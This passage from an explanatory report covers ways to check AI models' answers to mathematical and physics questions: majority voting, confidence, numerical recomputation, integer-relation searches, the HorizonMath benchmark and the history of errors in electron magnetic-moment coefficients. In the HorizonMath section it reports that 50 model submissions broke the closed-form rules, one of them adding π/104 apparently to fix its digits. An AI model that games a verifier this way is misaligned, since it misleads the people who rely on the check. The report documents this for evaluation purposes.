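Agreement across models can still be strong evidence on some questions. Liu had four models from different families answer the same problems. On MATH-500, all four gave the same answer to 85% of the problems, and that answer was right 99.5% of the time. On GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, a unanimous answer was right only 77% of the time. Liu examined the six unanimous answers marked wrong and found that two were correct but worded differently from the key. In one of the other four, all the models gave an energy per mole where the key gave it per gram.

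### Majority voting

A user can also run a model many times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. As the number of runs grows, the vote settles on the value the model gives most often. If the model gives the right value in 30% of its runs and no wrong value in more than 10%, the vote will almost always be right with enough runs. But if it gives the right value in 40% of its runs and one particular wrong value in 45%, the vote will almost always be wrong with enough runs, and a single run is more likely to be right.

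Taking a majority vote over a model's repeated answers can raise or lower the chance of a correct answer, depending on the question. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) ran two small models 64 times on each of 198 GPQA questions. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other. Average accuracy still rose by three or four percentage points, because the gains on the remaining questions were larger than the losses. These were older models with weak results on difficult multiple-choice questions, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a frontier model would do on a coefficient question.

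For stronger models on mathematics, voting among repeated runs usually improves accuracy modestly. The reasoning models that Althoubi tested were right about 95% of the time on MATH-500, and a vote among eight runs removed roughly a quarter of the remaining errors. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, Liu found little benefit from more than about eight runs of one model. That model's accuracy was 43% with 32 runs, while a panel of four different models reached 70% with one run each. Part of that gap came from stronger models on the panel. When Liu compared panels of equal individual accuracy, using different models added 12 to 17 points on the 2024 problems and close to zero on the 2025 problems.

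### What a model's confidence adds

Neither a model's statement that it is certain nor the probability it assigned to its answer is a reliable way to choose between conflicting answers to the same question. Bahuguna found that even in runs that disagreed with the majority, the letter a model chose was typically more than 700 million times as probable as its next most likely letter. Very high confidence was somewhat more common among correct answers across the whole benchmark, but the difference disappeared when Bahuguna compared right and wrong answers to the same question.

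Althoubi reached a similar result with eight models and five benchmarks, three of them mathematical. None of the seven methods that gave more weight to the votes of confident runs reliably beat a plain majority vote in any of the 280 combinations tested. When the smaller Qwen model gave its final answer a high probability, that answer was more likely to be correct with reasoning off, but less likely to be correct with reasoning on.

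Asking the model to assess its own work doesn't solve the problem. Liu had a model score its own twelve solutions to each 2024 AIME problem from 0 to 10 and submit the one with the highest score. This gave 30% accuracy, compared with 37% for a majority vote and 57% for picking a correct solution whenever there was one among the twelve. Althoubi also cites Mei and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models became more overconfident as they reasoned longer.

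Most of these experiments used models well behind the best of late 2026, and few tested plain statements of confidence such as "I am 95% sure". A user could measure how often a current model is right when it says this. Until someone has done so on the relevant kind of question, the statement should add little to the trust that the model's record already justifies.

### How the form of the answer matters

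A model can guess a limit of 1/2 far more easily than a twelve-digit integer. *MathArena* (2025), a paper on testing models with recent mathematics competitions, notes more generally that models can reach a correct final answer through pattern recognition or brute-force enumeration.

Lucky guesses inflate a model's record. Suppose a model can derive the answers to a share d of the questions and has a one-in-three chance of guessing each of the others. Its expected score is d + (1 − d)/3, so a model expected to score 70% can derive only 55% of the answers. The record is still a fair guide to other questions whose answers are as easy to guess, but it overstates the model's chances on a question like the one about 1000 × 1000 matrices.

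The value of agreement between runs also depends on the form of the answer. Suppose each run has a 50% chance of finding the limit of a(n), and wrong runs answer 0 or 1 equally often. Two wrong runs then match half the time, and an agreed answer has a 67% chance of being right. If the answer is a twelve-digit integer and wrong runs match only 1% of the time, that chance rises to 99%. In Althoubi's data, wrong answers matched about 75% of the time on questions with four options but far less often on AIME problems, which have 1,000 possible answers.

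A closed form such as 2/(3√(2π)) falls between these extremes. A solver who knows that the answer contains √(2π) can try a few simple fractions in front of it, and the wrong value from the symmetry argument, 1/(2√(2π)), has the same form.

Agreement between runs on a long or unusual answer does not rule out a shared mistake. If two runs leave out the same factor from the generating function in the matrix problem, they will expand the same wrong series and agree on every digit. GPT-5.6 Sol arrived at the wrong answer 35/384 four times, although nobody would guess that fraction by chance.

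### Whether to accept the answer

Accepting an unchecked answer from a strong model is easier to justify than it was a year ago. On research calculations like those in TheoPhysEval, GPT-6 Astra's error rate is probably below one in ten and may be far lower. The realistic alternative is often a calculation by a person, who also makes mistakes. Chandra and colleagues found errors in several of the experts' own solutions after the model disagreed with them. The model's answers cost less than $3 each on average, while a typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day.

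Accepting the answer unchecked also makes sense when a mistake would do little harm. If a check would catch any error, it is worth making when the harm from an error, multiplied by the probability of one, exceeds the effort of checking. With the interval for 49 out of 50, the harm must be at least 10 times the effort if the model's accuracy is at the bottom of the range, and about 280 times if it is at the top. For a physicist who wants a rough value to decide which of two ideas to pursue, the harm may well be below both thresholds.

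The main argument against relying on a model's record is that a user rarely knows whether it applies to their question. Benchmark questions have answers and usually lack the ambiguities that an ordinary user would leave in. A model with an excellent average can also get a particular question wrong every time, and more runs will then only make the wrong answer look more convincing.

Small error rates also add up when work depends on several unchecked values. If ten independent results each have a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 82%. At 89.5% each, it is 33%. A researcher who puts a model's coefficient into a longer calculation, or publishes it for others to use, therefore needs more assurance than someone who wants a rough figure.

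For many limit and coefficient questions, a computer can estimate c from the definition of a(n) in seconds, so there is little reason to rely on the model's track record alone.

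## Computing the value again by another method

Anyone who can compute a quantity from its definition can test a model's value without reading the derivation. This tests only the final answer, not the argument for it.

### Evaluating the sequence

The simplest test of a limit is to compute the sequence for larger and larger n. For a(n), a short Python program is enough:

```
from mpmath import mp, mpf, exp
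mp.dps = 30

def a(n):
    term = total = mpf(1)
    for k in range(1, n + 1):
        term *= mpf(n) / k
        total += term
    return exp(-n) * total
```

The program computes each term n^k/k! by multiplying the previous term by n/k. It uses mpmath, a library for high-precision arithmetic, because e^1000 has 435 digits before the decimal point and ordinary floating-point numbers only go up to about 10^308.

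| n | a(n) | √n · (a(n) − 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.583040 | 0.262595 |
| 25 | 0.552921 | 0.264607 |
| 100 | 0.526562 | 0.265622 |
| 400 | 0.513294 | 0.265877 |
| 1000 | 0.508409 | 0.265928 |

Because a(n) keeps falling as n grows, its limit cannot be above 0.5084. That rules out 1, which follows from wrongly assuming that the sum approaches e^n, but not 0.505. The error shrinks like 1/√n, so each further correct digit requires n to be a hundred times larger.

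### Cancelling the leading error

Richardson extrapolation gets much closer with the same values. Suppose that a(n) = L + c/√n + smaller terms, where L is the unknown limit. Replacing n by 4n halves the term c/√n, so that term cancels in the combination

2a(4n) − a(n) = L + smaller terms

With n = 100 this gives 2 × 0.513293829 − 0.526562199 = 0.500025459. The error is about 520 times smaller than that of a(400) alone. Direct evaluation would need an n of about 109 million to come as close.

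The remaining error shrinks like 1/n^(3/2), so quadrupling n divides it by 8, and a second round can remove it too. With b(n) = 2a(4n) − a(n), the second round gives (8b(100) − b(25))/7, which is about 0.5000001 and uses only a(25), a(100) and a(400).

The method works only if the assumed powers of n are right, which the computed values partly test. The drop from a(25) to a(100) is 1.99 times the drop from a(100) to a(400). This ratio should be near 2 if the error is proportional to 1/√n and near 4 if it is proportional to 1/n.

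### Recovering the coefficient

The last column of the table approaches c. Even at n = 10, the value is far from both 0.199, the answer from the symmetry argument, and 0.150, the answer from the solver who moved π outside the square root. The error in this column shrinks like 1/n, so subtracting the value at 100 from four times the value at 400 and dividing the result by 3 cancels the 1/n term. This gives 0.26596144, and the exact coefficient is 0.26596152.

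Someone who wrongly expected a 1/n term in a(n) would combine the same two values differently and get 0.2661, which is twice as far from c as the uncombined value at n = 400. Numerical fitting carries the same risk, because a program can find all three unknowns in a formula such as L + c/√n + d/n^(3/2) from many computed values, but the person running it has to choose the form. A small error in L also causes a large error in the estimate of c when n is large. If the solver subtracts 0.5001 instead of 1/2, the last column still looks reasonable at n = 100 but falls to about −0.73 by n = 10^8.

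The program starts from the definition of a(n) and uses neither Ramanujan's identity nor Stirling's formula, so a mistake in either could not affect it. This makes it an independent check, meaning that it doesn't share the method, code, source or assumptions that could contain the original error. A program that evaluated the model's own formula for θ_n would repeat any mistake in that formula. Physicists face the same problem with coefficients in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of electrons and light, where a second calculation is most useful if it uses separate methods and code.

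Two digits are enough to reject 0.199, but no number of digits would prove that c equals 2/(3√(2π)), because infinitely many other numbers begin with the same digits. Strictly speaking, even the rejection assumes that a(n) has an expansion of the stated form, since the first thousand terms of a sequence do not determine its later behavior. Rejecting a claim about one fixed quantity, such as a(10) or a particular integral, does not require this assumption. The claim is false if the claimed and computed values differ by more than the numerical error.

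### Counting small cases and substituting random values

Some coefficients are whole numbers that count something, and a computer can count the small cases exactly. In the FrontierMath question about 1000 × 1000 matrices, the answer was the number of ways to write 1000 as a sum of 1s, 4s, 5s and 6s, with two varieties each of 1, 4 and 5. For totals from 1 to 6, listing the ways by hand gives 2, 3, 4, 7, 12 and 18. Computer algebra software, which manipulates exact formulas, can expand the fraction given as the solution into a series, and the coefficients of t through t⁶ are the same six numbers.

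Suppose a model had given the 6s two varieties as well. Its series would still agree with the list for totals up to 5 and would first differ at 6, where it would give 19 instead of 18. The list also starts from sums, so comparing against it cannot catch a mistake in the step from matrices to sums.

A model may also state an identity, a formula that is supposed to hold for every value of its variables. A program can test it by putting in random values and comparing the two sides. If the two sides are different polynomials in one variable, each of degree at most 20, they agree at no more than 20 points, because their difference has at most 20 roots. The chance that this false identity passes a test at a whole number picked at random from a million is therefore at most 1 in 50,000, and the chance that it passes two independent tests is at most 1 in 2.5 billion. The arithmetic has to be exact,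 since rounding can hide a small difference.

No such guarantee holds for functions in general. For example, √(x²) = x is true for every positive x but false for every negative x, so the random test values have to be drawn from the whole range of x that the claim covers.

### From digits to a closed form

An integer-relation search starts from a decimal and looks for an exact formula. Given real numbers x₁, x₂, …, x_k, it looks for whole numbers a₁, a₂, …, a_k, not all zero, such that

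a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_k x_k = 0

The most widely used algorithm is PSLQ, devised by Helaman Ferguson. As Bailey and Borwein (2020) explain in *PSLQ*, it multiplies the list of numbers by a sequence of whole-number matrices that make the entries smaller. When it finds a relation, one entry suddenly drops to roughly the size of the rounding error, and a column of the matrix contains the coefficients. If it finds none, it gives a lower bound on the size of any relation that might exist.

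To use it on the coefficient of a(n), a solver might guess that c is a product of powers of 2, 3 and π. Its logarithm would then satisfy a relation with ln 2, ln 3 and ln π. With the extrapolated value 0.26596144,

2 ln c − ln 2 + 2 ln 3 + ln π

is about 0.0000006 away from zero. If it is exactly zero, then c² = 2/(9π), and c is 2/(3√(2π)).

A search with enough freedom will always find a match, even if it is only a coincidence. For example, 25/94 and c both equal 0.26596 to five digits, but they are unrelated. According to Bailey and Borwein, a search for an integer relation among k numbers, with coefficients of up to d digits, needs the numbers to at least k·d digits. *Parallel Integer Relation Detection* puts the practical requirement for PSLQ at about 15% above the theoretical minimum.

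*The Ramanujan Library* (Beit-Halachmi and Kaminer, 2024) turns this into a score by dividing the number of binary digits to which a relation holds by the number needed to write its coefficients, including a sign for each. A coincidence typically scores around 1, while the score of a true relation keeps rising as more correct digits are supplied. The paper treats 2 as the threshold for a relation worth pursuing. The fraction 25/94 scores 0.8. The relation between the logarithms scores exactly 2 with the extrapolated value of c and would score about 10 with thirty correct digits.

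A related safeguard is to hold back some of the digits for testing. *SO(8) Supergravity and the Magic of Machine Learning* (2019) describes finding a polynomial from 300 digits of a number and then testing whether it predicts the next 50. A wrong polynomial would match those 50 digits by chance about once in 10^50 attempts. *New Results for Euler Sums* (2023) starts from 400-digit values, and every relation in it holds for at least 63 digits more than the search needed to find it.

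Even so, the output is a conjecture. Beit-Halachmi and Kaminer point out that a relation can be right to 100 digits and fail at the 101st, and that such a near miss does not mean a similar relation is exact. Many conjectures of this kind turn out to be true. Bailey and Borwein computed a family of integrals from physics to over 1,000 digits and found numerically that they approach 2e^(−2γ), where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. That limit now has a proof. For another integral, which they computed to 250 digits, they found a formula that held 180 orders of magnitude beyond what chance could explain. They were confident in it, but their 2020 paper printed it with a question mark because nobody had proved it.

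### HorizonMath

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduces HorizonMath, a benchmark built on this kind of check. It has 113 problems from eight areas of mathematics and physics. Ten have known solutions and are used for calibration, and the rest are open. Most require a closed form for a constant that people can so far only compute numerically. Others require an object that beats a published record, or one that nobody has yet found. The checking programs are public, unlike the verifiers of FrontierMath: Open Problems.

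For a closed-form problem, the model submits a Python function that returns an expression. The benchmark evaluates the expression and compares it with a reference value, usually computed by numerical integration or by summing a series. It accepts the answer if the two values match to 20 digits, or to as many digits as the team has verified if that is fewer.

The prompt shows at most five significant figures. A model can use them to catch mistakes in its answer, but a formula fitted to them should be wrong in later digits. For example, if the coefficient of a(n) were one of the problems, the prompt might show 0.26596. The fraction 25/94 would match every digit shown but be wrong in the next one.

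A numerical match does not show that the submission is a closed form, because a program that integrates numerically will also produce 20 correct digits. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, therefore checks the submitted code and rejects numerical integration, root-finding, truncated infinite series, hard-coded digits and coefficients that look fitted. One rejected submission had added π/104 to another expression, apparently only to correct its digits. The team acknowledges that this screening can wrongly accept or wrongly reject a submission.

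The screening greatly affects the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, solved 10 problems. Another 50 of its submissions passed the numerical test but broke the rules. The best score was 13 out of 113, by GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, and seven of those 13 were calibration problems.

The other six are new results, and GPT-5.4 Pro had also found three of them. Two are improved bounds. One of these lowers the smallest known area for a union of 128 thin triangles from about 0.1148 to 0.1091. The other four are closed forms, including one for an integral whose value the prompt gave as about 1.77425:

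Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial beyond whole numbers. The expression agrees with the integral to 140 digits. Experts checked all six results, and the paper also includes a short derivation of this one.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe closed forms that pass the automatic check as "high-confidence conjectures until proven". An example in Bailey (2021), *Jonathan Borwein*, an article about the mathematician of that name, shows why they need this caution. The integral from 0 to infinity of

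cos(2x) · cos(x) · cos(x/2) · cos(x/3) · …

agrees with π/8 for more than 40 digits and then differs from it. If HorizonMath had asked for a closed form of this integral, π/8 would have passed the 20-digit test, and since it is such a simple expression, the screening would have had no reason to reject it. Coincidences like this are rare, and a 20-digit match is normally very good evidence. The improved bounds do not depend on such a match, because the program checks directly that the submitted object meets the stated conditions.

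### Patterns that hold for several cases

Bailey also describes a pattern that misled its discoverers for a while. In 2001 Jonathan Borwein and his father David published a study of integrals built from the function sinc(x) = sin(x)/x. The first is the integral of sinc(x) from 0 to infinity, which equals π/2. The second multiplies the function by sinc(x/3), the third by sinc(x/5) as well, and so on. The first seven integrals, up to the one that ends with sinc(x/13), are all exactly π/2. The eighth is

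467807924713440738696537864469/935615849440640907310521750000 · π

which is about 0.499999999992647π. It falls short of π/2 by about 2.3 × 10^(−11), so a comparison to ten decimal places would not reveal the difference. Jonathan Borwein at first suspected a bug in the computer algebra system.

Reading the integral as a probability explains the break. The integral equals π/2 times the probability that a sum of random numbers lies between −1 and 1. The first number is chosen between −1/3 and 1/3, the second between −1/5 and 1/5, and so on, with one number for each extra factor. Up to the factor with 13, the largest possible sum is 1/3 + 1/5 + … + 1/13, about 0.955, so the probability is exactly 1. The next factor raises the largest possible sum to about 1.022, so the sum can fall outside the range, but this happens only about once in 68 billion trials.

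In a well-known physics result, a language model extended a pattern from even fewer cases. Gluons carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists use a scattering amplitude to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a given way. Each gluon has positive or negative helicity, one of two possible orientations of its spin. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude can be nonzero when exactly one of n gluons has negative helicity. Textbook arguments suggest that it is zero, but they fail when the momenta satisfy a special alignment condition.

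The physicists worked out the amplitude by hand for n up to 6, where the expression already has 32 terms. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro reduced these expressions to short products for the case in which one gluon decays into the others. It then proposed a formula for every n:

A(n) = product, for m = 2 to n − 1, of (s_m + t_m)/2

Here s_m and t_m are signs, each 1 or −1. The sign s_m depends on the momenta of gluons m and m + 1, and t_m depends on the momentum of gluon 1 and the combined momentum of gluons 2 to m. Each factor is −1, 0 or 1, so the amplitude, apart from some standard factors, is also −1, 0 or 1.

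The formula was inferred from the four cases n = 3 to n = 6, so agreement with them could not confirm it. Confirmation came when an internal OpenAI model, after about 12 hours of work, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The physicists then checked the formula by hand with the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard procedure that builds the amplitude for n gluons from amplitudes for fewer. This check applies to every n. They also confirmed that the formula meets several conditions required of any such amplitude, such as a rule for what happens as the energy of one gluon goes to zero. A wrong formula would probably violate at least one of these conditions, but meeting them all would not prove the formula correct.

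The Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that the group spent a week breaking down the solution, checking the calculations and writing the paper. Six months later, *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026) cited the group's paper as confirming an earlier conjecture about where such amplitudes are nonzero.

### Limits that computed values do not settle

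Some sequences converge so slowly that computing more terms hardly helps. The sequence 1/ln(ln n) tends to 0, but it is still about 0.30 when n is a trillion and 0.18 when n is 10^100. It doesn't fall to 0.01 until n has about 10^43 digits. Anyone who looked only at values within reach of a computer would probably guess a positive limit.

Even formulas of the same type can converge at very different speeds. Beit-Halachmi and Kaminer evaluated one continued fraction to a depth of 1,024 and got 2,647 correct digits of e − 1. They evaluated another, which converges to 1/ln 2, to a depth of more than a million and got only five correct digits. They usually have to estimate the error from the difference between successive approximations, which can be far smaller than the true error when convergence is slow. The best remedy is often a different formula for the same quantity. Bailey recounts how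 slow convergence held up work on a family of infinite sums until Jonathan Borwein found an expression for them that a computer could evaluate quickly, in some cases to thousands of digits.

Computed values can also seem to converge when there is no limit. Suppose someone tosses n coins, removes those that land heads, tosses the rest again, and continues until no coins are left. Let r(n) be the expected number of rounds minus the base-2 logarithm of n. As n grows, r(n) keeps oscillating by about 0.0000016 on either side of 1/2 + γ/ln 2, which is about 1.3327, and the cycle repeats every time n doubles. For n above a million, this expression matches r(n) to five digits, so a model could easily give it as the limit.

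Extrapolation makes this mistake harder to notice. A person who computes r(n) for n = 1000, 4000, 16,000 and so on will see the values converge to many digits, because all these numbers fall at the same point in the cycle. Starting from 1500 would give a slightly different value. Trying several starting points is a useful precaution, but proving that a limit exists takes an argument about all large n.

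A numerical calculation can prove an answer when the answer is a whole number and the calculation's error has a proved bound. In the FrontierMath question about the orders of 2 and 3, the reference solution's error is at most 0.25 after the multiplication by 10^7. The rounded answer is therefore certain if the computed number is more than 0.25 away from the nearest whole number. The bound comes from a derivation, and further computing cannot show that this derivation is sound.

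## What repeated calculation of one physical coefficient has shown

Since 1947, physicists have repeatedly calculated the coefficients of an expansion that describes the electron's magnetism. This is probably the best-documented case of people checking coefficients that no quick computation can confirm. For three of the first five coefficients, a published value later turned out to be wrong.

### The expansion

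An electron behaves like a tiny bar magnet. Dirac's theory of 1928 predicts how strong the magnet should be, and the real one is about 0.116% stronger. This excess, the anomalous magnetic moment a_e, arises because the electron interacts with its own electromagnetic field. Quantum electrodynamics gives nearly all of it as an expansion:

a_e = C₁(α/π) + C₂(α/π)² + C₃(α/π)³ + …

The fine-structure constant α, about 1/137.036, measures the strength of the electromagnetic interaction. Each power of α/π is about 430 times smaller than the one before. Physicists often number the terms by powers of the electron's charge, so a paper on the "eighth-order" term is about C₄.

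| Coefficient | Diagrams | Value | Contribution to a_e |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 1.16 × 10^(−3) |
| C₂ | 7 | −0.328479 | −1.77 × 10^(−6) |
| C₃ | 72 | 1.181241 | 1.48 × 10^(−8) |
| C₄ | 891 | −1.912246 | −5.57 × 10^(−11) |
| C₅ | 12,672 | about 5.9 | 4.0 × 10^(−13) |

Each diagram shows one way for the electron to emit and reabsorb photons, and stands for an integral. According to *Tenth-Order Electron Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2014), the integrals for C₅ run over a 13-dimensional cube. Many are infinite, so physicists have to subtract the infinite parts and track exactly what they removed.

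The finite parts then largely cancel. *Calculation of the total 10-th order QED contribution* (2024) lists 3,213 distinct diagrams for C₅ that have no lepton loops, which are closed loops formed by an electron or one of its heavier relatives. Their contributions add up to 6.857, but to about 11,873 if one ignores the signs. An error of 0.01% in each contribution would change the total by more than 1 if all the errors shifted it in the same direction.

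Toichiro Kinoshita, who led much of this work for decades, thought he had finished after C₃. In *Tom Kinoshita, oral history interview by Bob Crease*, excerpts published by Predrag Cvitanović (2016), he recalls learning in 1976 of a planned experiment a thousand times more accurate than the last, which made C₄ necessary. He reused the algebra that he and Cvitanović had developed for C₃, since it worked for any order.

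### The second coefficient, 1950 to 1957

In 1950 Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll published

C₂ = −2687/288 + (125/36)π² − 9π² ln 2 + 28ζ(3) ≈ −2.973

where ζ(3), about 1.202, is the sum of the reciprocals of the cubes. The correct value is

C₂ = 197/144 + π²/12 − (π²/2) ln 2 + (3/4)ζ(3) ≈ −0.328

The wrong formula looks as plausible as the right one. Both combine the same types of term, but all four fractions differ, so a reader cannot find the mistake by comparing the two results.

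Karplus and Kroll believed they had checked their work, and their paper passed peer review. *Calculation of the anomalous magnetic moment of the electron* (Styer, 2012) quotes their footnote about "two independent calculations". According to Styer, only two people did the work, both postdoctoral fellows at the same institute, rather than the two groups Richard Feynman later described. Feynman wrote that the groups had made the same mistake because they compared notes near the end and ironed out their differences. Kroll later described the errors as arithmetical and said, "We had some internal checks but not nearly enough."

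Experiment at first seemed to confirm the wrong value. Kusch, in *The Electron Dipole Moment* (1966), describes how he and Seymour Koenig measured the electron's magnetic moment as 1.001146 times Dirac's value, using a ratio that Gardner and Purcell had measured in 1949. Karplus and Kroll's coefficient predicted 1.0011454. The match was so close that the only possible conclusion seemed to be that Gardner and Purcell had greatly overestimated the uncertainty of their measurement.

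In 1956 Peter Franken and Sidney Liebes remeasured the ratio and got 657.462 instead of 657.475. This small change raised the experimental result to 1.001168, which clearly disagreed with the prediction. Charles Sommerfield and André Petermann then each recalculated C₂ and got −0.328, which predicts 1.0011596. Petermann's two-page *Fourth order magnetic moment of the electron* (1957) appeared about seven years after the original paper.

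A later recalculation in Prague, *Electrodynamic Corrections to Magnetic Moment of Electron*, treated the divergent integrals differently and agreed with Petermann. A direct measurement on free electrons by Wilkinson and Crane also agreed with him, and implied a coefficient of −0.327 ± 0.005.

### The fourth coefficient, 1981 to 2017

Kinoshita and a colleague published the first numerical estimates of C₄ in 1981. Of its 891 diagrams, 373 have lepton loops, and physicists had calculated those by several independent methods. *Revised value of the eighth-order electron g-2* (Aoyama, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2007) reported the first independent check of the other 518. An error in those 518 could therefore have gone unnoticed for up to 26 years.

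The 2007 team included Kinoshita and Makiko Nio, who had produced the previous value. The team had written a program that generates the code for such integrals. The program was meant for C₅, and they tried it on C₄ partly to debug it.

Both the old and the new code grouped the 518 diagrams into 47 integrals. The two codes removed some of the infinite parts differently, so their values for an integral could differ without either being wrong, but the team could calculate what each difference should be. For the integral M18, the difference should have been 16.969 but was 17.190. The gap of 0.221 was more than ten times its uncertainty.

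To find the cause, the team examined M16, which has a similar but simpler structure, and compared the two programs term by term. A program can choose how to split an integral into infinite and finite parts, but it must use the same split when it subtracts the infinite part and when it later accounts for it. The old code used two different expressions for one such part. The same mistake changed M16 by only 0.029, too little for the numerical comparison to detect.

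The correction changed C₄ from about −1.728 to −1.9144 ± 0.0035. The change was more than 50 times the stated uncertainty, which covered only random error in the numerical integration, not mistakes in the code.

The new calculation was much less precise than the old one but still revealed a large error in the old result. It gave −2.205 ± 0.054 for the 518 diagrams together, while the uncorrected old total was about −1.993. The totals differed by about four standard deviations, but the values for M18 alone differed by more than ten, so comparing the parts made the error much easier to see.

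In *High-precision calculation of the 4-loop contribution to the electron g-2*, Laporta (2017) then computed C₄ to 1,100 digits, after twenty years of work. Kinoshita's group had estimated its integrals by Monte Carlo integration, which averages the integrand over randomly chosen points. Laporta expressed all 891 diagrams in terms of 334 basic integrals and computed those by solving difference and differential equations. His total for the 518 diagrams, −2.176866, agrees with the corrected 2007 figure, −2.179 ± 0.003, and rules out the earlier one.

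Laporta also used the PSLQ algorithm to look for exact formulas, searching among about 500 constants at a time with 9,600 digits. The resulting expression for C₄ still contained six constants that he knew only numerically.

### The fifth coefficient, 2019 to 2024

In 2019 Aoyama, Kinoshita and Nio reported 7.668 ± 0.159 for the part of C₅ that comes from diagrams without lepton loops. Volkov reported 6.793 ± 0.090 the same year in *Calculating the 5-loop QED contribution to the electron anomalous magnetic moment*. The difference was about 4.8 standard deviations, and Volkov could not explain it.

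Volkov had used his own code and his own procedure for removing the infinite parts. He and Kinoshita's group both used Monte Carlo integration, but they chose the random points differently. Kinoshita's group used VEGAS, a general-purpose program that adjusts its sampling during the run to focus on regions where the integrand is large. Volkov worked out a sampling distribution for each diagram from its structure. He also evaluated all 3,213 distinct diagrams separately, while the group had combined them into 389 integrals.

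Experiment could not decide between the two values, because the difference between them changed the predicted a_e by only about 6 × 10^(−14), less than half the uncertainty of even the best later measurement. In 2024 Volkov repeated his calculation with a different method of removing the infinite parts and got 6.857 ± 0.081, close to his first result.

Aoyama, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of the tenth-Order QED contribution to the anomalous magnetic moment*, found the cause by comparing all 389 integrals with the matching sums of Volkov's values. For the first integral, the group had −0.161 and Volkov had 0.581. The team derived an equation for the difference that the two procedures should produce, and it predicted −0.7385. The actual difference was −0.7418 ± 0.0063, which agrees with the prediction within the uncertainty.

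None of the 389 comparisons showed a clear discrepancy, which suggested that both sides had set up their integrals correctly. But the small leftover differences added up to 0.782, the entire disagreement. The team then sorted the diagrams by structure and found that almost all of the disagreement came from 98 diagrams in which, at one point, the electron emits a photon and reabsorbs it before anything else happens. The differences for these 98 added up to 0.994 ± 0.073.

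The team recalculated the 98 integrals with many more sample points, using about 32 million core-hours. Each new value was consistent with the old one, but 85 of the 98 were lower. If the old errors had been random, the probability of such an uneven split would have been less than one in a trillion. The sum fell by 0.803, which brought the team's result to 6.800 ± 0.128, in agreement with Volkov's. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (2025), a review of the theory, includes the team's updated value.

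The team knew Volkov's total and chose which integrals to recalculate based on where their results differed from his. The final agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had recalculated everything without knowing his answer. Still, they kept the same integrands and integration algorithm, and the shift was about eleven times its uncertainty. It is less clear exactly why the earlier runs were biased upwards.

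### How independent the second calculations were

A second calculation can only expose mistakes in the parts it does differently. The 2007 calculation of C₄ involved two of the same people as the old one, and used the same integration program and the same method for removing one of the two main types of infinity. Its code was independent, and so was its treatment of the other type, where the old calculation happened to have its error. A mistake in the shared method could have gone undetected. Laporta's result is a stronger check because the people, code and integration method were all different.

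Repeating a calculation without changing anything is much less useful. Kinoshita's group kept running its program for C₅ between 2019 and 2020, and the result moved only from 7.668 to 7.604. The group had concentrated on the integrals with the largest uncertainties and given less attention to the 98 that caused the problem, because those converged relatively well. Asking the same language model twice is closer to this kind of rerun than to Volkov's calculation, since the two runs share nearly everything.

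The timing of a comparison also matters. In Feynman's version of the C₂ story, the groups removed their differences before either had a final result, so their agreement was weak evidence that the result was correct. In 2019, both values for C₅ were in print before anyone knew why they differed, so neither side could quietly adjust its work to match the other.

Volkov also made the cause much easier to find by publishing a value for every diagram rather than only a total, along with 807 subtotals for comparison with other methods. Aoyama and colleagues needed these values to show that the disagreement was spread over many small differences, whereas in C₄ a single integral had stood out. Comparing individual parts works well for finding an error in one integral, but a small bias shared by many parts appears only when someone adds up related groups.

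### Inputs that two calculations share

Two otherwise separate calculations can share an error if they use the same number. For his first total for C₅, 5.862, Volkov added his own result to the Kinoshita group's value for the diagrams with lepton loops, about −0.931. Any mistake in that value would have shifted his total and the group's by the same amount. In 2024 he calculated this contribution himself and got −0.9377 ± 0.0035, which confirmed the group's value.

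The fine-structure constant, α, is another shared input. *Lepton anomalous magnetic moments* (2025) explains that predicting a_e from the coefficients requires choosing a value of α. One way to get a very precise value is to measure a_e and solve the expansion for α, but that value then depends on the coefficients being right.

The error in C₄ had entered the accepted physics in this way. When Aoyama and colleagues corrected it in 2007, the value of 1/α derived from a_e fell by 6.4 × 10^(−7), about seven times its stated uncertainty. Measurements on rubidium and caesium atoms gave α without using C₄, but they were too imprecise to reveal the error and agreed with both the old value and the new one. Two groups that had used the old α in other calculations could have agreed with each other and both been wrong. Putting that α back into the expansion and comparing the result with the measured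 a_e would not have revealed the error either, because the two would have matched whatever the value of C₄.

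## Checking the derivation step by step

When no second calculation is available, a checker has to examine the derivation itself. In a step-level check, the checker splits the derivation into separate claims, tests each one against the problem statement and earlier claims, and looks for the first that fails.

The derivation of the coefficient c in a(n) = 1/2 + c/√n + … splits into four claims:

1. The number θ_n in Ramanujan's identity tends to 1/3.
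2. The identity gives a(n) = 1/2 + (1 − θ_n) · e^(−n) · n^n/n!.
3. By Stirling's formula, √n · e^(−n) · n^n/n! tends to 1/√(2π).
4. Therefore c = (1 − 1/3)/√(2π) = 2/(3√(2π)).

An invalid step is a claim that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. For example, if the solver wrote θ_n instead of 1 − θ_n in the second claim, the coefficient would be 1/(3√(2π)), about 0.133. A computer can help locate the mistake. At n = 10, θ_n is about 0.3363 and e^(−n) · n^n/n! is about 0.1251, so the faulty formula gives 0.542 for a(10), but direct calculation gives 0.583.

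A gap is a claim that may be true but lacks an adequate argument. For example, a solver who wrote that θ_n tends to 1/3 "by standard estimates" would reach the right answer but leave out the hardest part of the proof.

A citation is false if the source does not contain the result or proves it only under different conditions. For example, the central limit theorem shows that a(n) tends to 1/2 but not how fast, so a solver cannot cite it for the value of c. The checker usually has to open the source to find a false citation.

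### Steps that most need checking

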